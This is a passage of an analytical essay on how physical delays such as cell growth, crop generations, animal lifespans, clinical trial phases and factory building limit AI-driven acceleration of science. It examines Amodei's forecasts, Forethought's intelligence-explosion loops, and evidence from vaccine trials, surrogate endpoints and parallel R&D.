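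Gravity is also an unusually favourable subject. Einstein had one law to find, with centuries of astronomical records to check it against. An engineer with a new battery wants to know how a particular mixture will behave after a thousand charges. That depends on impurities and tiny cracks, and there are no past records of either for a new mixture.

### Which waits disappear

Rereading old data makes a new test unnecessary if researchers can use the data to distinguish between the competing theories. A builder can also skip the test by making one device that works under every hypothesis, as long as one of the hypotheses is true. For example, a charger that accepts two voltages works on either one, so nobody has to test the outlet first. This approach fails when the solutions conflict, as when a doctor would have to give a patient ten drugs that interfere with one another.

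Combining tests cuts the number of rounds, and running several short, weak tests at the same time can replace one long test. Both methods can often use existing equipment, but neither makes a single test faster. A faster test saves time immediately only if someone already has the instruments to run it and a reason to trust the result.

Faster apparatus takes time to build first, so it saves time overall only if it is used often enough. If a test takes 30 days, and a machine that could do it in 3 takes 300 days to build, then a single test would take 303 days with the new machine, but 100 tests in a row would take 600 days instead of 3,000. The machine starts to save time at the twelfth test.

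Faster thinking would shorten whatever share of those 300 days goes on design, but someone would still have to make, deliver and assemble the parts.

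## The case that delays bind at first and loosen later

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei expects physical delays to limit a very capable AI heavily at first, and then expects the AI to find ways around more and more of them. He forecasts 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in 5 to 10 years. Amodei has worked as a biologist, but he also runs Anthropic, which sells AI systems, so he has a commercial interest in the answer.

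The 5 to 10 years begin when "powerful AI" exists. He uses the term for a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and can run as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. It has no body, but it can direct people, robots and laboratory equipment.

### Marginal returns to intelligence

Economists call the extra output from one more unit of an input, when the other inputs stay the same, its marginal return. An air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots. Amodei suggests treating intelligence in the same way, by asking how much being smarter helps with a given task, and how soon. He lists five things that can limit the benefit:

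1. The speed of the outside world. Cells, animals, hardware and human correspondents all take their time, and many experiments build on earlier ones.
2. The need for data. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
3. Intrinsic complexity. In a chaotic system whose errors double every day, measuring a thousand times more precisely extends a forecast by only about ten days.
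4. Constraints from humans, such as trial rules, habits and the behaviour of governments.
5. Physical laws, such as the speed of light.

Because of the first limit, Amodei thinks a major project like a cancer cure may have an "irreducible minimum" duration that more intelligence can't shorten. This minimum applies to the whole project, so it depends on the number of rounds as well as the length of each test.

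Most of the limits loosen over time. An AI might find a way to use cells in a dish for experiments that used to need live animals, help build a bigger particle accelerator, or make the clinical trial system less bureaucratic. Amodei calls the speed and order of these changes the key question, and he tries to answer it field by field rather than giving a general schedule.

### How one discovery a year becomes ten

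Amodei thinks a very small number of discoveries drive more than half of all progress in biology. Biologists make perhaps one a year, and most are tools for measuring living things or changing them precisely. His examples include genome sequencing, better microscopes and CRISPR, a method for editing genes. He guesses that powerful AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often, which would fit 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10 years.

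He gives several reasons to think that a shortage of talent limits these discoveries. The same few researchers often make them, which suggests skill more than long searching. Many could have been made earlier, and many came from small projects that nobody had thought promising. Perhaps most of them don't depend on one another, so an AI could pursue many at once.

Amodei is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, but very sceptical of 100 years in one. A thousand years in ten is also 100 a year, but a fixed delay at the start matters more over one year than over ten. If a major advance takes three successive eight-month rounds of experiments (these numbers are invented), no advance can arrive in the first two years, however many projects run side by side. Over ten years, that leaves eight in which results can arrive from as many projects as the laboratories can hold.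 But if each advance needs the one before, only five can arrive in ten years.

### Why tenfold at all?

Amodei reports that many biologists doubt AI can do much for them, because they think it can analyse data but cannot produce more or better data. He replies that he means a virtual biologist that designs experiments, has them run and invents new methods, not the analysis tool they are picturing. This answers the objection about data, but ten times as many projects would still need far more benches, animals and technicians, unless the AI also chose its experiments much better.

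CRISPR is also weaker evidence than he suggests. He writes that people knew about this part of the bacterial immune system in the 1980s but took another 25 years to see that it could edit genes. In 1987, however, researchers had found only a strange repeating pattern in bacterial DNA. They did not show that it belonged to an immune system until 2007, and to do so they needed experiments and the sequences of many viruses. A smarter biologist might well have saved years, though probably not all 25.

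The fact that the same people keep making discoveries has another possible explanation, which is that early success brings money, equipment and good students.

Getting ten times the progress from ten times the tools also requires an extra assumption. If tools account for half of progress and the other half continues at its old rate, total progress is 5.5 times as fast, and 5 to 10 years bring about 28 to 55 years' worth. If instead each advance takes equal time to invent a tool and to apply it, and only invention speeds up tenfold, Amdahl's law gives an overall speedup of just 1.8 times. Amodei avoids both results by saying that everything else in biology and medicine mostly follows from the tools, which may be true over a century but is harder to believe over five years.

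His forecasts for particular diseases are looser still, and he says he did not use a rigorous method to make them. He notes that cancer death rates have fallen by about 2 per cent a year, which would cut them by 64 to 87 per cent over 50 to 100 years. He thinks a cut of 95 per cent or more is possible, which would take almost 150 years at the old rate. He also expects the human lifespan to double, to about 150 years, but concedes in a note that people may not be able to tell within 5 to 10 years whether it has.

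### The year-long drug trial

Amodei argues that much of the slowness of clinical trials comes from testing drugs that barely work. He is partly right, because the number of patients a trial needs varies roughly inversely with the square of the drug's effect. A drug with three times the effect needs about a ninth as many patients. A smaller trial can finish recruiting sooner, but researchers still have to follow the patients for as long as the effect takes to appear.

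Amodei points out that regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID-19 in nine months, and thinks two would have been enough. Vaccine trials in a pandemic are unusually quick, though, because researchers only have to wait until enough participants have caught the disease. He assumes a very effective drug could take about a year from start to finish, with a few tries before one succeeds.

Drug candidates usually take much longer, 7 to 8 years, to pass through the American or European regulatory process, according to Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026). At that pace, a drug designed on the first day of powerful AI would reach patients near the end of the 5 to 10 years in his medical forecast, and if it failed there would be no time for another. His forecast therefore depends on cutting this delay severely, at least for the best drugs.

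In the same essay, he writes that AI simulation or analysis may soon replace many slow clinical steps, including some animal tests of toxicity. He wants regulators to set standards now for accepting such methods, and warns that without reform a flood of new candidates would overload the system. He puts more weight than he did in 2024 on delays that governments could remove.

Amodei has not changed his forecast. In 2024 he wrote that, if powerful AI came soon, the medical advances could be complete in 7 to 12 years, or between 2031 and 2036. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he says AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years, which gives the same dates.

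### Three loops with different waits

Amodei has become more emphatic about AI that improves AI. In 2024 he expected this to matter less than people might imagine, because other limits would reduce the effect of extra intelligence outside AI. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he says AI may be only one or two years from building its successors without human help. Both statements could be true, because AI could improve very fast while cell cultures grow at their usual speed.

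But improving AI also involves waiting. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill, describes three feedback loops and orders them by time lag.

| What AI improves | Main wait | Chance that this loop alone would accelerate |
|---|---|---|
| Software | About 3 months to train a new model | About 50% |
| Chip technology | Many months to adapt factories and make new chips | About 65% |
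| Chip production | Years to build new factories | About 80% |

Forethought expects AI to take over the work in the same order. Software research is entirely virtual, and AI companies can observe their own researchers to learn how to automate it. Chip research depends on specialists' unwritten knowledge and on physical experiments. Making more chips without people would also require robots that can mine materials and build and run factories.

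A loop accelerates if each doubling of AI capability takes less time than the one before. This happens when doubling the research input more than doubles the output. For software, Forethought cites a central estimate of 1.2 doublings of output per doubling of input, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. In a simple model where progress depends on all the research done so far, each doubling takes about 11 per cent less time than the last at a value of 1.2, and almost three times as long at 0.4. The range therefore includes both explosive growth and a rapid slowdown.

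The loop in which robots build more robots and factories has the longest delays, but it is also the one Forethought considers most likely to accelerate. Twice as many robots can build about twice as many robots and factories, as long as raw materials last, while doubling software research may not yield twice as many improvements.

Forethought also argues that long lags might shrink, because the quickest feedback loop starts first and the AI it produces then helps find faster ways to make chips and build factories. In its rapid scenario, a burst of software progress lasting months shortens these lags before progress slows. In its gradual scenario, better software and chip design are not enough to speed up AI progress, so it starts at about the pace of 2020 to 2024 and accelerates only as industry expands. Forethought finds both scenarios fairly plausible.

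People can also add waits on purpose. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, quotes Amodei's promise that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on more capable AI. Häggström considers this hopelessly short. If a cycle takes three months, two more weeks would lengthen it by about 15 per cent at most, since older models can continue the research in the meantime.

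The numbers in this debate vary widely in quality. The three-month figure for training describes ordinary practice in 2025, and the 1.2 is a very uncertain estimate based on data. Forethought calls its percentages very rough, and they leave out regulation and conflict. Amodei's figures (one discovery a year, "more than half" and a tenfold speedup) are informed guesses.

### Why only tenfold?

Some readers on LessWrong, a forum where people often discuss very advanced AI, raised the opposite objection. In the discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, one commenter complains that Amodei seems to imagine a million AIs staying slightly smarter than the best humans for 5 to 10 years, without arguing why progress would stop there. In reply, a commenter doubts that anyone can be confident there is no way round most of his bottlenecks, when AI could put more thought into each than humanity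 has ever spent on anything.

Amodei says only that some of these delays may never disappear completely, not that there is no way around them. He gives little reason to think that AI far more capable than the kind he defines would run into the same limits at the same speed. His guess of tenfold comes from imagining many more talented researchers, but a much more intelligent AI might find kinds of experiment that they would not.

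Another reader uses his own argument about tools against him. If a few tools drive progress in biology by cutting through complexity, AI should invent such tools in other fields too. The reader suggests molecular machines, or failing that humanlike robots, which might speed up experiments at least tenfold compared with relying on people. Robots could remove idle hours and slow handling, but they would not make a mouse age faster.

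The boldest forecast in the discussion also depends on the disputed question of how long physical delays will last. The reader who objected to the million AIs expects that if AI beats top human experts in 2027 and whoever is in control goes as fast as possible, energy production could grow more than ten-billion-fold by 2035. That is about 33 doublings in eight years, or one every three months. Anyone who thinks power plants and factories will take years to build will therefore reject the forecast.

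One reader suspects that Amodei's tenfold pace is partly a forecast of what people will allow, in which case the physical limit could be higher. Amodei writes that the pace is probably close to the limit of what society can absorb without extreme turbulence, and he assumes an AI that respects laws and avoids harming people.

### Where the three views part

Four disagreements account for most of the distance between these positions:

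1. How much biological waiting could anyone remove? Kelly expects experiments on living things to need months or years whatever the intelligence behind them, while Yudkowsky and Soares expect fast thinkers to replace or avoid most slow tests. Amodei needs good drugs to take about one year instead of seven or eight.
2. How far can parallel tests and simulation replace tests in sequence? Amodei's forecast requires most major discoveries to be independent of one another. Narayanan and Kapoor think that much of the learning has to come from gradual use in the real world, where each step depends on the last.
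3. How short can building become? New instruments, laboratories, robots and chip factories could all shorten later waits, but someone has to build them first. Forethought's scenarios differ largely in how soon that happens.
4. Does a delay slow growth, or only postpone it? The answer depends on whether the wait happens once or recurs in every cycle, as the time to build new factories does in Forethought's chip production loop.

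## How much of a biological experiment or trial is unavoidable waiting

Biologists wait for cells to divide, plants to set seed, animals to grow old and patients to recover or relapse. People have already shortened some of these waits a great deal without much help from AI, and their methods suggest which others could shrink.

### Cells and DNA

McCarty writes in *Levers for Biological Progress* that *Escherichia coli*, the standard laboratory bacterium, divides about every 20 minutes in ideal conditions, that human cells divide about once a day, and that cloning a gene takes up to a week. To clone a gene, researchers copy its DNA, insert the copy into a small loop of DNA called a plasmid, and put the plasmid into living cells, which copy it as they grow. Each step takes several hours to a day.

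McCarty doubts that 20 minutes is a physical limit for *E. coli*, and he seems to be right. The cell needs about 40 minutes to copy its DNA, according to *Metabolism at Evolutionary Optimal States*, but it divides in about half that time because it starts new copies before the old one is finished. Ribosomes, the structures that build proteins, set a firmer limit because they also have to build the protein parts of new ribosomes. *Costs of ribosomal RNA stabilization affect ribosome composition at maximum growth rate* puts this limit at about six minutes, because a ribosome contains roughly 7,400 amino acids and an existing one can join about 21 per second. Even strains of *E. coli* optimised for growth take much longer than that to divide.

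*Vibrio natriegens*, a bacterium from a salt marsh in Georgia, doubles in as little as 9.4 minutes. *Is faster always better?* (Brückner, Scherer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the bacterium has about 115,000 ribosomes per cell when growing fastest, compared with 70,000 in fast-growing *E. coli*. But *V. natriegens* needs salt, which can corrode equipment, and about twice as much oxygen as *E. coli*. In one experiment in two-litre tanks, extra oxygen produced more cells but not much more of the protein the researchers wanted.

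The time saved in an ordinary experiment is modest too. A single bacterium needs about 23 doublings to become ten million cells, which takes nearly eight hours at 20 minutes per doubling and a little over three and a half at 9.4 minutes. The four hours saved matter most in a laboratory that closes at night, because a step that used to run overnight now fits into an afternoon.

Researchers save more time by not growing cells at all. In cell-free methods, they break cells open, keep the liquid containing the machinery that reads genes, and add DNA to it. Preparing that DNA as a circular plasmid takes at least three days, according to *Established and Emerging Methods for Protecting Linear DNA in Cell-Free Expression Systems*, but a machine can copy a linear piece in about three hours. Linear pieces yield much less protein, because enzymes in the liquid attack their ends. *In silico Design of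 Linear DNA for Robust Cell-Free Gene Expression* reports that a whole experiment shortens from one or two weeks to one or two days. *Rapid cell-free forward engineering of novel genetic ring oscillators* adds that preparation takes no longer for a more complicated genetic circuit, because researchers can add each part as a separate piece.

These shortcuts work when the cell is only a tool for copying DNA or making protein. A researcher studying how a gene affects living human cells can't use a salt-marsh bacterium instead. Growing a million human cells from a single edited one takes about 20 doublings, or 20 days. Researchers can skip most of that wait by editing a million cells together, but then they get a mixture in which some cells lack the edit.

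Experiments also go wrong for reasons unrelated to growth. McCarty quotes the biologist Sam Rodriques, whose laboratory needed six months to discover that a chemical leaching from a rubber gasket was spoiling a reaction. Better reasoning might make such a search much shorter, though someone would still have to test each possible cause.

### Crops

Plant breeders have shortened a wait that looked natural. Wheat in a field produces one generation a year, and a glasshouse normally gives two or three. Watson, Ghosh and colleagues (2018), in *Speed breeding is a powerful tool to accelerate crop research and breeding*, achieved up to six generations a year in spring wheat, durum wheat, barley, chickpea and pea, and four in canola. Speed breeding typically means giving the plants 22 hours of light a day. Breeders can save more time by harvesting the seeds before they ripen. *Faster, Smarter, Precise*,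 a 2026 review, cites reports of four to seven generations a year in similar cereals and legumes.

Soybeans need a different method because long days delay their flowering. *Rapid generation advancement in soybean* (Habib, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol that gives the plants 12 hours of light a day until they flower, about 24 days after sowing, and 22 hours a day after that. When researchers harvested green seeds at 58 days, 92 per cent germinated, compared with 44 per cent when the plants had stayed on 12 hours. The full cycle took 63 days, which allows nearly six generations a year. But nobody has yet compared cycle lengths under the two light schedules in the same varieties, so it is unclear how much of the speed comes from the light.

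Breeders want fast generations because they need plants that breed true. When two pure lines are crossed, the offspring carry both versions of every gene that differs between the lines. Each generation of self-pollination halves the share of those genes for which a plant still carries both versions, so six generations reduce it to 1.6 per cent. That takes three years at two generations a year, or one year at six.

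Breeding a new variety still takes years. *Simulations of rate of genetic gain in dry bean breeding programs* assumes that speed breeding fits the first four generations into one year instead of four, while the other four still take a year each, so the whole cycle falls from eight years to five. Breeders need seasons in the field to compare yields. Habib and colleagues found no published soybean protocol that checked whether traits measured in the growth chamber matched those in the field.

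### Animals

A mouse pregnancy lasts about 20 days, and the pups need another six to eight weeks to mature, so a generation takes about nine to eleven weeks. Laboratories have mostly saved time by using fewer generations. Moving a gene from one mouse strain to another used to take about ten generations of crossing. By testing the pups' DNA and breeding only from those with most of the wanted strain's DNA, researchers can do it in about five. If they edit fertilised eggs of the right strain, the first altered pups arrive after one pregnancy, although getting a stable line usually takes more breeding.

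Lifespan studies can take a different shortcut by starting with old animals. Mice commonly live for two to three years, but a laboratory that always keeps some old ones can start a drug trial without first waiting for mice to age, though it still has to wait for them to die. In 2009, researchers at three American sites reported that the drug rapamycin extended the lives of mice that first received it at 600 days old. The age by which 90 per cent had died rose by 14 per cent in females and 9 per cent in males.

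Even half a primate's lifespan is a long wait. Two American teams began testing whether eating less makes rhesus monkeys live longer, one in 1987 and the other in 1989. In 2009, the second team reported fewer age-related deaths among the monkeys that ate less, but in 2012 the first team reported that eating less had not improved survival. The teams later attributed much of the disagreement to differences in the monkeys' diets and ages. Testing that explanation with new monkeys could easily take another 20 years.

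### The parts of a clinical trial

Companies usually test a drug on people in three phases. Phase 1 tests safety and dose in a small group, phase 2 looks for the first signs that the drug works, and phase 3 compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment in a larger group. IQVIA's *Accelerating Drug Development from First in Human to Approval* (2026) gives a median of ten years for the whole process in 2025. IQVIA runs trials for drug companies and sells data about them.

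Single trials are much shorter than IQVIA's ten years. Cho, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting clinical trial duration via statistical and machine learning models*, used data on 90,366 trials and found a median duration of 7.5 months in phase 1, 23.3 in phase 2 and 22.5 in phase 3. These medians add up to about four and a half years, less than half of IQVIA's figure. The comparison is rough, because the two sources cover different sets of drugs and a company may need several trials in one phase. Duration also varies greatly by disease. Phase 3 trials averaged 14.8 months for vaccines and 58.6 months for cancer.

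*Global Trends in R&D 2025* (Roland, 2025) puts the gaps between trials at 17 months per drug programme, and *Global R&D Trends 2026* (IQVIA Institute, 2026) reports that they grew by three months in 2025. Marty Makary, then commissioner of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), gave a much higher figure, saying that 45 per cent of the time from phase 1 to the application for approval is "dead time" for paperwork and other administration (Axios, *FDA to use AI to track clinical trials in real time*, 2026). That would be about four years out of nine. His figure may include administration during trials, which would explain part of the difference, but Axios does not say how he arrived at it, and he was announcing a programme to reduce the delay.

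Britain's RECOVERY trial, which tested existing drugs on patients in hospital with COVID-19, shows how quickly people can run a trial when they remove most of the avoidable delay. The first patient joined on 19 March 2020, nine days after the researchers drafted the plan. By 8 June they had 6,425 patients in the comparison of the steroid dexamethasone with usual care, and on 16 June they announced that it reduced deaths. The trial measured deaths within 28 days, so those four weeks made up almost a third of the 89 days between the first patient and the announcement. RECOVERY could recruit from a huge number of patients already being treated in hospital, and doctors had known the drug for decades.

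| Part of the trial | Usual time | A fast case | What sets the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission to start | 30 days for the FDA, often months for ethics boards and hospital contracts | 9 days from draft plan to first patient (RECOVERY) | How fast people can check the plan |
| Recruitment | About 16 months | About 12 weeks for 6,425 patients (RECOVERY) | How many suitable patients exist and agree |
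| Treatment | Days to years | A single dose | How fast the drug acts |
| Follow-up | Weeks to years | 28 days (RECOVERY) | When the outcome happens |
| Review | 10 to 12 months | 55 days, according to the FDA's commissioner | How fast people can check the data |

The recruitment figure comes from Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026), in which an IQVIA executive reports that enrolment took 16.3 months in 2025, up from 14.9 in 2024. He also gives 8.9 years for the whole process in 2024, while Roland's 2025 article gives 9.3 for the same year, so changes of a few months in these statistics probably mean little.

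Regulators are trying to shorten both the review and the gaps. The FDA now gives some companies vouchers for a review of one to two months, and its *Commissioner's National Priority Voucher (CNPV) Pilot Program* lists nine approvals by mid-July 2026. One of these, for a combination treatment from Janssen, took 55 days. RAPS's *This Week at FDA* reports a dispute over whether that speed was unprecedented, as Makary claimed. Cutting a review from eleven months to six weeks shortens a ten-year process by only about 8 per cent.

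Trials that send results to the regulator as they come in could save more time, because the next phase might begin without a pause. The FDA started two such trials in 2026, one in lymphoma and one in lung cancer. When it announced them, it had received and checked data signals from the lymphoma trial, so the transmission works, but the FDA had not yet shown that either trial would finish sooner.

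### What enrolment buys

Vaccine trials usually end when enough people have caught the disease for a fair comparison. If the researchers need E cases, have N untreated participants, and a share r of those participants falls ill each month, the wait in months is about

t = E / (N × r)

Suppose a vaccine trial needs 150 cases among its unvaccinated participants, and 1 per cent of those still at risk catch the disease each month. Reaching 150 cases takes one month with 15,000 unvaccinated participants. With 1,500 it takes about ten and a half months, slightly more than ten times as long, because fewer people remain at risk as others fall ill. The trial also needs about as many vaccinated participants for comparison.

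Adding participants saves less and less time. Going from 1,500 untreated participants to 3,000 saves five months, but going from 15,000 to 30,000 saves only two weeks, and finding the extra 15,000 people may take longer than that. Researchers can also save time by choosing places where the disease is spreading quickly, since doubling r helps as much as doubling N.

The formula applies to any outcome that researchers count as it happens, such as heart attacks or relapses. It does not apply to a fixed follow-up period. A study of five-year cancer remission must follow each patient for five years, whether researchers enrol 500 patients or 50,000. If enrolment takes 16 months, the study lasts six years and four months, and instant enrolment would shorten it by about a fifth. A larger trial might show much sooner that relapses are rarer with the new drug, but researchers would still have to wait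 to learn whether the benefit lasts.

### The COVID-19 vaccines

Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine, developed with the US National Institutes of Health, reached public use less than a year after the virus's genome was published. The mumps vaccine of the 1960s, often named as the previous record, took about four years.

| Date in 2020 | Step |
|---|---|
| 11 January | Chinese scientists make the virus's genome public |
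| 13 January | NIH and Moderna settle the vaccine's design |
| 16 March | Phase 1 begins |
| 29 May | Phase 2 begins |
| 27 July | Phase 3 begins |
| 22 October | Phase 3 finishes enrolling about 30,000 people |
| 30 November | Moderna applies for emergency authorisation |
| 18 December | The FDA authorises the vaccine |

Designing the vaccine took two of the 342 days. This was quick partly because researchers had already learned from earlier coronaviruses how to hold the virus's spike protein in the right shape. An AI that designed vaccines instantly would have saved two days, though it might have saved years if the earlier research had not existed.

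Most of the saving came from overlapping steps that companies normally do in sequence. Moderna began phase 2 and phase 3 while researchers were still following people from phase 1. Companies also manufactured doses before they knew whether their vaccines worked, and would have thrown the doses away if the vaccines had failed. Money saved time here because it paid for work that might have turned out to be useless. The US government agreed to buy 100 million doses from Pfizer in July 2020 and another 100 million from Moderna in August. Pfizer's vaccine was developing on a similar schedule to Moderna's. The FDA authorised Pfizer's vaccine on 11 December, and Americans started getting it outside trials three days later.

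Enrolling more people also shortened the wait. In Moderna's phase 3 trial, 185 of the roughly 15,000 people in the placebo group fell ill, a rate of about half a per cent a month. At that rate, a trial a tenth of the size would have needed more than two years to collect as many cases.

Even so, Moderna could not have gone much faster with the trial it had planned. Participants got two doses 28 days apart, and the FDA wanted at least two months of follow-up after the second dose for half of them. If all 30,000 people had joined on 27 July, that follow-up would have been complete around 24 October. Moderna's application and the FDA's review took 18 days, so authorisation could have come around 11 November, about five weeks earlier than it did.

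Amodei's suggestion that two months would have been enough looks doubtful for this design. Researchers counted cases only from two weeks after the second dose, or 42 days after the first, so a two-month trial would have had about 18 days to collect them. A different design, such as one that tested a single dose, could have been faster.

The trial also could not show in 2020 how well people would be protected a year later. Authorities accepted that uncertainty because waiting would have led to many deaths.

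### Surrogate endpoints

A *surrogate endpoint* is a stand-in test in a clinical trial, an early measurement that replaces the outcome that matters to the patient.

HIV is the best-known case in which a faster measurement has successfully replaced a slow outcome in drug trials. Untreated infection usually takes around ten years to cause AIDS, but a good drug lowers the amount of virus in the blood within weeks. In the 1990s, researchers who had followed patients for longer found that those whose virus levels fell were less likely to develop AIDS or die. Since the late 1990s, the FDA has approved HIV drugs based on virus levels after 24 to 48 weeks. Companies no longer have to wait years for results on each new drug, but only because researchers had already followed earlier patients for that long.

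A surrogate measure failed disastrously in the case of two heart drugs. People who have extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly, so in the 1980s doctors prescribed encainide and flecainide, which suppress the extra beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial then compared the drugs with a placebo in patients whose extra beats the drugs had already suppressed. Over an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs died, against 26 of the 743 on placebo. The death rate was more than twice as high on the drugs, even though they had improved the surrogate by reducing extra beats.

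HIV causes AIDS, so a drug that removes the virus removes the cause. Extra heartbeats were partly a sign of a damaged heart, and the drugs that suppressed them could also trigger more dangerous rhythms. An AI that understood the heart better might have suspected the problem, but doctors at the time also thought they had a convincing explanation of why the drugs should work.

### Human challenge trials

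In a human challenge trial, researchers deliberately infect volunteers instead of waiting for them to catch the disease. This can raise r from 1 per cent a month to half or more within days. The FDA approved a cholera vaccine for travellers in 2016 largely on evidence from such a trial. Volunteers received the vaccine or a placebo, then drank cholera bacteria ten days or three months later. The vaccine prevented about 90 per cent of moderate and severe cases at ten days and 80 per cent at three months.

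Preparation can use up the time saved, as it did with COVID-19. British researchers had to produce a suitable batch of virus, find a safe dose and get ethical approval before they could infect volunteers, so they did not start until March 2021, three months after the first vaccines had reached the public. Of the 34 volunteers in the main analysis, 18 became infected. At that rate, 150 infections would require only about 280 untreated volunteers.

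Challenge trials suit diseases that doctors can treat or that rarely harm young, healthy people. Giving volunteers cancer would be unethical, and it would not shorten a trial much, since tumours take time to grow and relapse.

Amodei estimates that a very effective drug could get through testing in about a year, which is possible for some diseases. Phase 1 could take two months, enrolling a single large trial three, treatment and follow-up four, and review two, for a total of eleven months. This schedule leaves no gaps between stages and requires an outcome that appears within four months. A drug meant to prevent relapse over five years could meet it only if regulators already trusted a surrogate outcome.

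### Where AI-designed drugs stand in 2026

No drug labelled as an AI discovery had reached the market when Transformer reported on the field in 2026. Companies mostly claim to have saved time before the first human test. In 2020 the British company Exscientia said it had found a drug candidate for obsessive-compulsive disorder in less than 12 months, compared with a typical four and a half years. Its partner dropped the drug after phase 1.

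Insilico Medicine, which has also published trial results, says it took about 18 months to get from a new biological target to a drug candidate for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs, and less than 30 months to reach phase 1. Nobody can check how long the same project would have taken without AI.

The phase 2 results, published in June 2025, cover 71 patients who took the drug rentosertib or a placebo for 12 weeks. Patients on the highest daily dose could breathe out about 98 millilitres more air than before, while those on placebo lost about 20. This is encouraging, but the groups were small and the true gain could be from about 11 to 186 millilitres. Insilico began treating patients in mid-2023 and announced the first results in November 2024, so the 12-week test took well over a year to run. Large trials in this disease usually measure breathing over a full year,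 and designing the molecule with AI will not shorten that.

The broadest evidence comes from IQVIA, which compared AI-enabled drug programmes at small companies with similar programmes that did not use AI. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, reports that 75 per cent of the AI-enabled programmes succeeded in phase 1 over the latest three years, a substantially higher rate than the others. In phase 2 they did about as well as the others, and too few had been through phase 3 for a meaningful comparison. The AI-enabled group was fairly small because IQVIA included only programmes it had confirmed used AI.

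Roland points out that if AI were only getting weak drugs through phase 1, more of them should have failed in phase 2, and they did not. But phase 1 mainly tests safety, and most of these programmes used AI to design a molecule for a known biological target. The results are therefore stronger evidence that AI improves molecules than that it improves ideas about what causes disease.

Better molecules can save some time. If the success rate in phase 1 rose from an assumed 50 per cent to 75 per cent and nothing else changed, companies would need a third fewer candidates for each approved drug. But failures in phase 1 waste the least time, because half of those trials last less than eight months. A company loses far more time when a drug fails in phase 3, and there is no good evidence yet that AI prevents that.

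Roland found no effect of AI on overall speed. Development became slower in 2025, as trials lasted longer and the gaps between them grew. Even if Exscientia's figures were right and typical, saving 3.5 years before the first human test would shorten a 14.5-year process by only about a quarter.

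## How far experiments run side by side can replace experiments run in turn

Amodei's forecast depends on most major discoveries being independent of one another. When each experiment depends on the last, extra laboratories still save time, but far less.

If each test takes a week, a chemist needs almost two years to compare a hundred finished catalysts on one bench, but only a week on a hundred benches.

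Now suppose she has only one catalyst and needs its result to decide what to make next. She would save some time by using the other benches to test catalysts she might want later, but at a much higher price, because most of those would probably be irrelevant.

### Building several designs at once

In 1961 the economist Richard Nelson used the development of a fighter aircraft as an example of independent attempts. Scherer (2011) retells and extends the example in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*. A prototype costs $10 million, takes 20 months to build and fly, and shows whether the design is good or poor. Finishing a good design costs another $50 million and takes another 20 months, while finishing a poor one costs another $100 million and takes another 50 months. Each design has a 40 per cent chance of being good. When the air force builds several prototypes, it finishes a good design if it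 finds one.

| Plan | Average cost | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| One prototype | $90.0 million | 58.0 months |
| Two at once | $88.0 million | 50.8 months |
| Three at once | $90.8 million | 46.5 months |
| Five at once | $103.9 million | 42.3 months |
| Up to three, one after another | $80.4 million | 65.7 months |

Building two prototypes is faster and cheaper than building one. The second prototype costs $10 million and saves $50 million if the first design is poor and the second is good. The chance of that is 24 per cent, so the second prototype saves $12 million on average. Further prototypes save more time but cost more money than they save. If the air force would pay $1 million to finish a month sooner, it should build three.

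Building more prototypes cannot bring the total below 40 months, because someone still has to test a design and then finish it. With five prototypes, the average is within two and a half months of that minimum.

Scherer added the plan in the last row, which Nelson had left out. Under it, the air force builds a second prototype only if the first is poor, and a third only if the second is poor. This plan is the cheapest and the slowest. Scherer argues that the choice of plan should depend on how much benefit the aircraft would bring during the months that a faster plan saves.

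*The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (Nelson, 1959) recommends developing designs in parallel when the advance is large, nobody knows which design is best, and prototypes are cheap compared with the whole system. The atomic bomb programme met at least the first two conditions. American officials initially backed five ways of producing the material for a bomb. The centrifuge was one of the two favourites in December 1941, but it proved too difficult, and officials cancelled its production plant in November 1942. A programme that had relied on the centrifuge alone would have had to start again with another method.

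Even when attempts are independent, running all of them at once can waste money. In one of Scherer's examples, each project has a 5 per cent chance of success, and the team wants a 95 per cent chance that at least one succeeds within six periods. The cheapest schedule starts 6 projects in the first period, then 7, 8, 10, 12 and 17 in the periods that follow. If an early project succeeds, the team does not pay for the later, larger batches.

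Scherer also found that working in turn becomes more attractive when projects are not independent and finished ones make later ones more likely to succeed.

### Searching with many tests per round

Suppose an engineer has a million temperature settings and wants to find the highest one that a part can survive. The part survives every setting up to some threshold and fails at every setting above it. If she can run only one test per round, she should test the middle of the remaining range each time, which rules out half of it. Twenty rounds are enough, because halving a million 20 times leaves a single setting.

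With nine evenly spaced tests per round, she can divide the range into ten parts each time, so she needs only six rounds. In the table, each round is assumed to take 30 days.

| Tests per round | Rounds | Total tests | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 600 |
| 3 | 10 | 30 | 300 |
| 9 | 6 | 54 | 180 |
| 99 | 3 | 297 | 90 |
| 999 | 2 | 1,998 | 60 |
| 999,999 | 1 | 999,999 | 30 |

The general formula is

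rounds ≈ log n / log(p + 1)

where n is the number of settings, p is the number of tests per round, and the engineer rounds the answer up. To halve the number of rounds, she has to square p + 1. This is cheap at first. Three tests per round save 300 days compared with one, and the whole search needs only ten more tests. Saving the last 30 days takes about 500 times as many tests as the two-round search.

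No other choice of settings can guarantee an answer in fewer rounds. Because the part survives up to some point and fails beyond it, a round of p tests has only p + 1 possible outcomes. After r rounds there are at most (p + 1)^r possible sequences of outcomes, and the engineer needs a different sequence for each of the n possible answers.

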